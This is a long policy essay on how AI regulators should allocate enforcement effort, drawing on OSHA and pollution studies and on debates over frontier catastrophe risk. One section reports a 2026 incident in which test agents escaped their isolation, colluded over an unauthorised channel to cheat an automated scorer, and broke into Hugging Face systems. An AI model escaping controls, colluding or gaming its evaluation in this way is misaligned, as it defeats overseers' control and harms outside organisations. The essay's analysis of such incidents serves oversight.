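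Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people may mean that few applicants knew enough to object, rather than that nearly every employer obeyed the law. The comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), supports this reading. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool is screening them, and the department had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed the tool nor posted the required bias audit. Applicants who get no notice have a valid complaint but are the least likely to make it. The department also handled complaints poorly, taking them in inconsistently and keeping incomplete documentation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

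The department also proactively reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not confirmed violations, but the gap suggests that the department's reviewers missed many. Replacing complaints with inspections won't help if inspectors can't recognise a bad audit, and reviewing posted audits can't identify employers that posted nothing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller calling enforcement "ineffective". The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

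The comptroller's audit was a police patrol in the original sense of one public body checking on another. Such checks may matter more at the state level. Seifter (2018) argues in *Further from the People?* that campaign groups and the press watch state agencies less closely than federal ones. Many American AI rules are state laws, so a state agency could neglect one for years without much criticism.

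There is less evidence on staffing. The estimates for AI safety institutes don't show how many people at the FTC or in an attorney general's office work on AI, or how many complaints those agencies leave unread.

### Should regulators follow public concern?

Regulators who respond to public concern may be doing their job. The public pays for them and is affected by the companies they oversee. Different harms can't be measured in a common unit, so widespread anger about one is evidence of how serious people consider it. If Ofcom had answered the outcry over Grok by saying it was busy with a less noticeable problem that affected more people, many citizens would reasonably have felt that its priorities were wrong. An agency that ignores what people care about may also lose the political support it needs to work on anything else.

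This argument is weaker when the people who complain don't represent the people who suffer. If victims in one neighbourhood are half as likely to complain as victims in another, a regulator that counts complaints gives each victim in the first neighbourhood half the weight. Legislators can make complaining easier for groups they want to help, as Bawn notes, but they will seldom think to do this for people who don't know they have a problem.

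Relying on callers can weaken democratic control. *How the Public Became the Caller* traces how telephones and centralised call centres changed American policing during the 20th century. Private individuals increasingly decided what the police should deal with, and elected officials had less say over strategy. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* makes a related criticism of politicians who monitor regulators through easily gathered signals from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents. If the subject is much more complicated than the signals, regulators' decisions will be biased and inconsistent.

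Public opinion can also lead to less enforcement. Heese (2014), in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, found that the SEC was less likely to act against companies that employ many people relative to their size. He attributed this to political pressure from a government that knows voters want to protect jobs. Those who defend the SEC's response to headlines as democratic should also explain whether they consider this leniency democratic.

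Cameron and Gordon describe a further problem they call pandering. When voters can see what a politician does but not the results, the politician may choose popular actions that don't work. The public can easily see a regulator open an investigation into a famous chatbot, but the investigation's effect on users may take years to measure. The public might be better served if it could also see how many investigations led to a change and how many harmful systems the regulator found without receiving a complaint first.

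Voters can also want officials to look for harms that voters can't detect, as they do when they pay for restaurant inspections. In that case, proactive inspection is as democratic as answering complaints. The staff of New York State's elected comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of its hiring law even though the city had received only two complaints.

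## How should a regulator divide its effort to prevent the most harm?

A regulator that looks for problems without waiting for complaints still has to decide where to look. That decision should depend on how much harm one more inspector would prevent in each place, including harm at uninspected companies that behave better because of an inspection elsewhere. Economists have measured such effects for workplace safety and water pollution, and their results give some idea of what to expect with AI.

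### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when it offers more expected benefit than other uses of the same time and money. A company that thinks this way will break a rule if

G > p × F

where G is the company's gain, F is the penalty, and p is the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers the violation and traces it to the company. Suppose an employer saves $100,000 by not testing its hiring software for bias, as the law requires, and runs a 5% risk of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $50,000, so skipping the test pays.

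A penalty above $2 million would deter this employer. But the harm from a violation can be much larger than the company's gain, and making the company bear the full expected cost of the harm, H, takes a penalty of

F = H / p

If a violation does $5 million of harm and the authorities catch 1% of such violations, the penalty should be $500 million, so that each penalty covers the harm from 100 violations.

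Few deployers could pay $500 million. A company worth $20 million can lose at most $20 million, so with a 1% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is at most $200,000, however large a fine the law allows. Statutory limits on fines also cap the expected penalty. If the chance of getting caught rose to 25%, a $20 million penalty would be large enough to deter this company.

The formula also implies that if visible and hidden harms carry the same penalty, a company that causes both would have good reason to fix the visible ones first. Suppose a famous chatbot company has a 50% chance of getting caught over a violation that does $5 million of harm. A $10 million penalty gives it an expected cost of $5 million, equal to the harm. For an obscure lender that does the same harm but has a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $100,000, or 2% of the harm.

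Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the chance of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment. If companies react the same way, finding more violations would work better than raising fines. Whether they do is very uncertain, because that view was about offenders such as burglars.

The formula also assumes that companies know what they are doing. An employer that buys screening software may not know that it rejects too many older applicants. The threat of a large penalty could persuade the employer to test the software, or to avoid any test whose results a plaintiff might later obtain.

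Becker aimed to minimise society's total loss from crime, not to eliminate every offence. That loss includes the cost of police, courts and punishment as well as the harm. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, calls the result an "optimal amount of crime". Becker also subtracted the offender's gain from the harm, which many people would refuse to do for an employer that saves money by discriminating. But even if we ignore the gain, catching the last few offenders may cost more than the harm they do.

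### Where to send the next inspector

Detection costs money, so a regulator has to ration it. To prevent the most harm, it should divide its staff's time so that the last month of work in each area prevents the same amount of harm. If one more month would prevent $3 million of harm in hiring and $1 million in lending, the regulator should move staff time from lending to hiring until the two amounts are equal. An area should get no staff if the first month of work there would prevent less harm than the last month elsewhere.

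The invented figures below show how much this can differ from dividing effort according to total harm. Each inspector costs the same, and the last five columns give the harm each additional inspector would prevent in a year.

| Area | Total harm a year | 1st inspector | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scams run from abroad | $200m | $1m | $0.8m | $0.6m | $0.4m | $0.3m |
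| Chatbots | $100m | $10m | $6m | $4m | $3m | $2m |
| Tenant screening | $20m | $5m | $2.5m | $1m | $0.5m | $0.2m |

With six inspectors, the regulator prevents the most harm, $30.5 million, by putting four on chatbots and two on tenant screening. Dividing them roughly in proportion to total harm would put four on scams and two on chatbots, and prevent only $18.8 million. Scams do the most damage, but these inspectors can do little about criminals in another country.

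Suppose the regulator has four inspectors, all working on chatbots, and can hire a fifth. Chatbots do five times as much harm as tenant screening, but the fifth inspector would prevent $5 million of harm by starting on tenant screening and only $2 million by joining the others.

A first inspector can do a lot of good because the worst and easiest cases are still there to find. Inspections can also deter violations. If companies know that nobody ever checks tenant-screening software, the chance of being caught is zero, and so is the expected penalty, however large the fine. Even occasional inspections raise both above zero.

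But a first inspector can also achieve very little. New York City's reviewers seem to have missed many of the problems in employers' bias audits. If they lacked the expertise, hiring one more person like them would not have helped much. In a technical field, inspectors might prevent almost no harm until the team includes a statistician and a lawyer, and then prevent a great deal. The regulator must then either build a whole team or leave the field alone.

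To follow the rule exactly, a regulator would need a table like this one with real numbers, which regulators seldom have. They also have other reasons to depart from the rule, such as the outside pressure that affects which companies the SEC investigates.

### What random inspections revealed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, has an unusually good estimate of what its inspections achieve because a programme chose some workplaces at random.

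Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It then listed the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates, and about 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office didn't have the staff to inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. The chosen workplaces and the rest should therefore have been alike except for the inspections.

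*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the two groups using the lists from 2001 to 2010. The sample had 16,141 entries, and some workplaces appeared in more than one year. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This implies that a typical workplace on these lists would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

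Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. It could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted that inspections would prevent the most injuries. It would have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries would happen. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade. They found similar benefits in the later years when they built the models from earlier years' data alone, so OSHA would not have needed hindsight.

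The first of these methods applies the allocation rule to individual workplaces. The other uses only expected harm, and it worked nearly as well among factories and warehouses that get much the same inspection. That is encouraging for regulators who can estimate where harm is greatest but not how companies will respond. Expected harm would probably be a worse guide for choosing between chatbots and tenant screening, because a regulator would need different skills for each and might be much better at one of them.

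OSHA had been choosing workplaces to inspect by their past injury rates. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same three researchers point out that a workplace with a bad record is not necessarily among the most dangerous today. A regulator that chose AI companies by counting their past incidents would have the same problem, and its counts would also be biased towards incidents that reached the news.

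The study depended on records that AI regulators mostly lack. OSHA requires employers to log work-related injuries, checks a sample of the survey answers against the logs, and can impose large fines for inaccurate ones. Still, some injuries go unreported, and an inspection could change how carefully an employer keeps its records. The researchers focused on injuries that kept people off work, which employers are less likely to misreport.

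### One press release and 210 inspections

These estimates cover the workplaces OSHA inspected. In a separate study, *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) examined what happens at other workplaces when OSHA publicises what it found at one. This is a form of general deterrence, the effect of punishing one offender on everyone else.

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. One release, about a poultry plant in Georgia, described missing guardrails and makeshift wiring, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

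OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably very similar to one with a $39,000 penalty, but more likely to end up in the newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry, near those penalized just above the cutoff and near those penalized just below it.

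The offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Within 5 kilometres of a workplace just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73% of the 2.3 that inspectors would otherwise have found. The margin of error in Johnson's online appendix is wide, ranging from a reduction of about a fifth to a reduction of 100%.

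The effect was smaller across larger areas, at about 30% for all workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains how Johnson turned this into a number of inspections. In the three years after a press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in that area and industry. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace reduces violations at its next inspection by 48%. A 30% improvement at 311 workplaces is therefore equivalent to

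311 × 30% ÷ 48% ≈ 194

inspections. Johnson's published figure is 210, presumably because the original inputs were not rounded.

Different assumptions would change this figure a lot. The earlier study put the effect of an inspection at 28% to 48%, and using the low end would raise the figure from 194 to about 333. In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometres and concluded that a press release was worth "at least 40" inspections. These figures all leave out improvements at workplaces that OSHA never inspected, so they may be too low.

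However, OSHA could not have replaced 210 inspections with a press release, because it needed an inspection to find each serious case it publicised. Only about 1% of inspections led to a penalty of $40,000 or more, Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter in *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*. It would also be a mistake to multiply 210 by 2.4 and credit each press release with preventing 504 serious injuries, because the 210 measures rule violations and the 2.4 comes from workplaces that OSHA had singled out for their high injury rates.

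But injuries did fall. The 2017 draft counted inspections triggered by a death or by an accident that put at least three workers in hospital. In the three years after a penalty just above the cutoff, there were 0.13 fewer such inspections within 5 kilometres, a drop of nearly half.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted that anyone could credit a press release with a fall in injuries, because so many other things affect safety. Comparing cases on either side of an arbitrary penalty cutoff answers much of this objection, because other influences should be about the same on both sides. Foulke also told Safety+Health that an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would get no press release, and asked which employers have the biggest safety problems. This point is stronger, because a rule that publicises only large penalties can miss harm from many small violations.

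An article from the Cato Institute objects on principle that the releases embellished what were still only allegations and so undermined the rule of law. A false accusation in the newspaper can do damage that a successful appeal won't undo. The objection would be stronger for AI, where experts can disagree about whether a system discriminated at all. A regulator could partly address it by waiting for a settlement or a ruling, but that would delay the publicity.

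### Why the neighbours improved

Johnson's results suggest that managers who read about a penalty responded more from worry about seeing their own company in the newspaper than from a belief that OSHA was getting stricter. Companies improved on rules that the press release hadn't mentioned about as much as on those it had, which would be odd if they were only learning what OSHA was looking for.

Employers seem to have feared how workers would react. A press release reduced violations within 10 kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were strong, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where they were weak. Customers can matter too. Johnson mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that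 their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

Publicity can also bring a regulator new information. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 OSHA press releases and more than a million tips from workers. After a release, tips about other companies in the same county and industry rose by about 15% for six months. This amounted to about 400 extra tips, or less than one per release. These tips led to an estimated 172 more inspections, which found 845 violations.

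Tips increased mainly after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and only tips on the same subject as the release rose significantly. Workers apparently learned that a hazard they already knew about was illegal, and who to tell. The effect was also concentrated in places far from an OSHA office, where inspectors visit less often. This is some evidence that a little extra effort does the most good in neglected areas.

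Heese and Leonelli found that inspectors detected more violations nearby after a press release, while Johnson found fewer. Both can be right because Johnson measured violations per inspection, whereas Heese and Leonelli measured total violations in a county and industry, which rise when inspectors visit more workplaces in response to tips. A regulator that judged its publicity by the number of violations it found could conclude the opposite of what had happened, whether that number rose or fell.

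### Fines on paper mills

Fines seem to have worked differently in Shimshack and Ward's (2005) study of water pollution, *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, which followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills exceeded their pollution limits 423 times, and regulators fined them 24 times, with an average fine of $48,000.

One additional fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect fell to roughly a quarter the year after that. Other mills in the state reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

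This is surprising under Becker's formula. Twenty-four fines for 423 violations is a rate of about 6%, and 6% of $48,000 is less than $3,000 per violation, a small sum for a large paper mill. But managers have to guess the probability of a fine. If no mill in the state has paid one for years, they may reasonably guess that the probability is close to zero, and a single fine shows that it isn't. Shimshack and Ward therefore attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation.

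The estimate relies on only 24 fines, and compliance was already high. In an average month just over 2% of mills were in violation, so a cut of two-thirds would have brought that below 1%. One fine might reduce violations much less in an industry where they were common and expensive to stop.

Paper mills also differ from most AI deployers in that regulators already knew about most of their violations, because the mills had to report their own emissions every month and faced criminal penalties for lying. When one mill was fined, the others learned that the regulator was willing to punish the violations it could see. A lender with an unfair scoring model might read about a fine and accept that the regulator is willing to punish violations, but still expect nobody to find out about its own model.

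### What happened when newspapers closed

If fear of publicity restrains companies, they should behave worse when the local newspaper closes. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested this with 33 American daily newspapers that closed between 2003 and 2015. They compared 1,357 nearby plants, stores and offices owned by listed companies with others in the same states and years where no paper had closed.

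In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at these sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, so the violations that regulators caught had evidently become more serious, or at least more expensive. Two results make it less likely that local decline caused both the closures and the violations. The increase was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, and the results were similar for closures attributed to the arrival of Craigslist, the classified advertising site that took much of the newspapers' income.

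These figures include only violations that regulators detected. If reporters had also been helping regulators find violations, the closures reduced detection too, and misconduct rose by more than the figures show.

The effect was concentrated in large companies and those that local newspapers had covered heavily. Less visible companies in the same counties hardly changed when the newspaper closed, presumably because they had had little to fear from it. Publicity had been deterring the companies that were already visible, which suggests that a regulator can't count on news coverage to restrain obscure ones.

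### When would publicity deter quiet AI harms?

These studies suggest that publicising a case will change other companies' behaviour only if they see themselves as similar to the company in the news. Johnson's draft found no effect on workplaces in other industries, even those within 5 kilometres. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns AI agents that escaped from a test environment. Other frontier laboratories run similar tests and will probably study the complaint closely. A company that scores prospective tenants runs no such tests, and the lawsuit would not help it find out whether its scores disadvantage Black applicants. It would learn much more from a case against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company that has faced a discrimination claim.

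The other companies must also have something to lose from exposure. OSHA's press releases worked where employees had the power to make trouble. Rejected tenants have little power over a screening company, since landlords choose the software and the tenants may never learn its name. A landlord might not mind a tool that turns away some good tenants, as long as enough others apply. But landlords and employers can be liable for discrimination themselves, and a supplier that loses their trust could lose business quickly, as the flavouring manufacturer did when it lost Starbucks. An article in a property managers' newsletter might therefore threaten such a supplier more than one in a national newspaper.

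Even a worried company needs to know how to comply. Any manager who reads about missing guardrails can check their own company's, and iTutorGroup's alleged rule about birth dates would have been almost as easy to fix. A model that ranks people on hundreds of weak signals is much harder to fix, because removing the obvious signals may leave others that stand in for them. An announcement about such a model would be more useful if it described the test that investigators ran, the gap they found and the change that reduced it. Saying only that "the algorithm discriminated" would give a conscientious supplier little to act on. The fuller description might also persuade other suppliers that the regulator could catch them in the same way.

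The Federal Trade Commission's cases over false AI marketing meet these conditions fairly well. Any company that advertises an accuracy figure can see that the case against Workado applies to it and knows how to comply. But it can comply by changing the advertisement without changing the product.

A regulator can put these considerations together by estimating the total harm that a case would prevent:

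V = D + n × q × h

Here D is the harm prevented at the company itself, n is the number of similar companies, q is the share of them that respond, and h is the harm that each responding company prevents. Suppose that a case against a frontier laboratory would prevent $10 million of harm directly, and that three of five similar laboratories would respond, each preventing another $4 million. The case would prevent $22 million of harm in total. A case that takes the same effort against a tenant-screening company might prevent only $1 million directly, but there may be 300 similar companies, each of which would prevent $200,000 if it responded. If a tenth of them respond, the total is $7 million, and the laboratory is the better target. The tenant-screening company becomes the better target if half of them respond, because the total is then $31 million.

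These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice can depend on q, which the regulator partly controls. OSHA sent its press releases to newspapers and trade publications that similar employers were likely to read. Heese and Leonelli found no significant increase in tips after releases that no news outlet covered.

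## Do the dangers of frontier AI justify the extra scrutiny?

The argument for giving frontier developers extra scrutiny rests mostly on the possibility that one of them might one day build a model that helps somebody kill a million people. No disaster of that size has happened, and people disagree enormously about how likely one is. A regulator can fairly easily compare a case against a frontier laboratory with one against a tenant-screening company if each would prevent a few million dollars of harm, but the comparison is much harder when it has to include such an uncertain disaster.

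### The argument for watching a few developers closely

We can't learn much about rare disasters from past harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no AI system has killed a million people in the four years since. If the chance of such a disaster had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for four years would have been 96%, and if it had been one in a million a year, almost 100%. Four years without a disaster therefore barely help us tell these two risks apart, although one is 10,000 times as high as the other. The models also keep changing, so a good record with the models of 2023 is weak evidence about those of 2027.

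Some harm is also impossible to undo. Australia's government eventually repaid Robodebt's victims, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. (Price doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each model or each year, which would matter a great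 deal.)

Developers have too little reason to prevent such disasters themselves. Kolt (2024) argues that the leading laboratories underinvest in safety because they are racing one another and are unlikely to bear the harm they cause to society. Fines and lawsuits can't fully correct this, because no company can pay more than it is worth. The government therefore has more reason to examine developers before a disaster happens.

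Frontier developers are also few, and a flaw in one of their models can reach every product built on it. If 2,000 businesses use the same model, its developer can correct a fault once, whereas an inspector who visited the businesses would have to find it 2,000 times. But scrutiny of developers helps only with faults in the model. Inspecting an AI laboratory would not have found the problems in Robodebt, which used no frontier model, or in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where an all-or-nothing repayment rule caused the financial ruin.

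The advantage of having few companies to watch may not last, either. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so rivals will soon get around any attempt to keep dangerous abilities inside a few companies. They would rather invest in resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic biology orders. This is a good objection to using frontier scrutiny to contain dangerous abilities, but a weaker one to using it as an early warning, because a hospital that learns what the best models can do has some months to prepare before such models are widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

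### How much depends on the probability

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a team of inspectors could cut its probability by a tenth. Suppose also that the same team would prevent $300 million of harm a year if it worked on hiring, lending and insurance software instead.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe in a year | Expected harm a year | Harm the team would prevent at frontier developers | Where the team does more good |
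|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion | Frontier developers |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion | Frontier developers |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million | Everyday software |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 million | Everyday software |

The team does equal good in both places if the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 3,300 a year. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 should therefore send the team to the frontier developers, but someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should not.

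The team's effectiveness matters just as much. If it could cut the probability by only a hundredth, the catastrophe would have to be ten times as likely, about 1 in 330 a year, to justify sending the team to the laboratories. Johnson, Levine and Toffel could estimate how many injuries a workplace inspection prevents, but nobody has a comparable estimate for an inspection of a frontier model.

Some scrutiny of frontier AI is much easier to justify than giving it priority over other oversight. An AI safety institute that costs $10 million a year would prevent more expected harm than it costs if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than one in a million. But the same $10 million might prevent even more harm if a regulator spent it inspecting insurers.

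This kind of calculation can also justify almost any demand if someone imagines a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If the claimed loss is $10 quadrillion, for example, a chance of about one in three million a year is enough to justify sending the whole team to the laboratories. Price considers this objection reasonable in general but not relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

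Kapoor and Narayanan don't trust those probabilities. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster needs either similar past events or a dependable theory to support an estimate. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable data or theory.

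In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among people with strong records of forecasting other events was 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of trying to persuade one another. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, those risks are roughly 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. The invented team's choice changes at 1 in 3,300, which lies between them. Informed people evidently disagree by enough to reverse this sort of answer, though we can't use these figures to decide where a real team should go, because extinction would be far worse than a $10 trillion loss.

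We can't settle this question by trusting whoever has the best forecasting record. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

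Price replies that people often have to act on rough probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a decision. Because wrongly dismissing the risk could do so much harm, Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. That seems right for light requirements such as testing and incident reporting, which make sense across a wide range of probabilities. It is less convincing for a ban on releasing certain models, which would impose large and immediate losses on people who may reasonably reject the risk estimate used to justify it.

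### The Hugging Face break-in

One part of the catastrophe argument no longer depends on forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without any human telling them to, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

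Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get around.

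The model responsible for most of the activity was for internal use only, so a regulator that examined only products on the market would have missed it. OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. If a developer can take that long to find out what its models are doing, outsiders have good reason to check.

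Legislators were also worried about such events before the attack. The three state frontier laws, which all predate it, mention loss of control.

People who agree on these facts still draw different conclusions about catastrophe. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. This is Cotra's personal view, not METR's. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy, which Olson thinks distracts from OpenAI's failures and inadequate safeguards. Both readings give an inspector a reason to visit OpenAI, but they differ over whether better safeguards would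 be enough.

The damage fell far short of any definition of a catastrophe, and a break-in by agents trying to cheat on a test is little evidence about the chance of a million deaths. But the break-in showed that agents can escape a leading company's controls and attack an outside organisation, which some people had considered speculative. It also doesn't seem to have been an isolated case. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) mentions attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong.

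Even OpenAI, the best-known AI company, received less outside inspection than its news coverage might suggest. The three investigators spent a total of six days there, and their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation and data. OpenAI also decided how to respond. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring.

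### How 272 experts rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in.

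For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparably grave, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with no new precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
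|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The ranking gives some support to frontier scrutiny, since the first three risks depend heavily on what the most capable models can do and how fast companies build them. The experts also considered governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks, while users and the public were the most exposed. But false information can come from any chatbot in everyday use. Even with precautions, the chance of catastrophe also stayed above 10% for two other risks that testing a model's hacking skills would not address: environmental harm, and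 inequality and unemployment.

The order of the top five risks means very little. Only 0.05 points separate them on a five-point scale, and the margins of error around their probabilities overlap. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and the group varied from risk to risk.

A financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, as do a million deaths, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues had planned to set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

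Even experts may respond to how salient a risk is. Saeri and colleagues also asked every participant to choose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. The category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may be more salient to them, or that the severity scale misses something they care about.

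A regulator couldn't use this ranking alone to assign staff, because that decision depends on how much harm the staff would prevent, and the study did not cover which measures work. The drop between the last two columns of the table, about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, doesn't settle this. The survey described the precautions in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined very different ones, and a risk that starts high has more room to drop.

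### When small harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that frequent small harms could themselves cause a catastrophe. Most writing on the subject assumes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that escapes human control. The other type, accumulative risk, comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make a society less able to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

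Suppose fake videos make people distrust the news and election results, and automated fraud makes them distrust their banks. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity for a week. The country would once have coped, but now few people believe the government's instructions, and many rush to withdraw their savings.

The formula for aggregate harm is misleading here if we measure each harm's severity separately. Suppose total damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous disruptions. One disruption does 1 unit of damage, nine do 81 and ten do 100, so the tenth adds 19 units. Preventing the tenth would therefore do 19 times as much good as its damage in isolation suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that the harms of existing AI systems may worsen other threats to humanity's survival.

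Kasirzadeh's argument that harms from AI could accumulate until a society collapses is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that only frontier models could cause a catastrophe. But societies also repair themselves. Dutch institutions kept working after the childcare benefits scandal, for example, and fraud can lead banks to improve their security. Kasirzadeh does not try to work out the critical thresholds, and without them nobody can tell how close a society is to collapse. This makes the argument about as hard to test as the prediction of a superintelligent takeover.

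The argument about accumulating risks also seems to apply to some everyday harms more than others. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination among the risks that could accumulate, along with manipulation, surveillance and job losses. A flood of false news damages something everyone relies on. A scoring model that costs 5,000 borrowers $300 each is a good target for a regulator because it harms those borrowers, whether or not it adds to any risk to civilisation.

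Regulators also have reason to work on documented harms because they can find out whether they are succeeding. A regulator that inspects lenders can count wrongful loan refusals before and after its inspections. One that tries to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 will probably never know whether it did, so it could waste money for years.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

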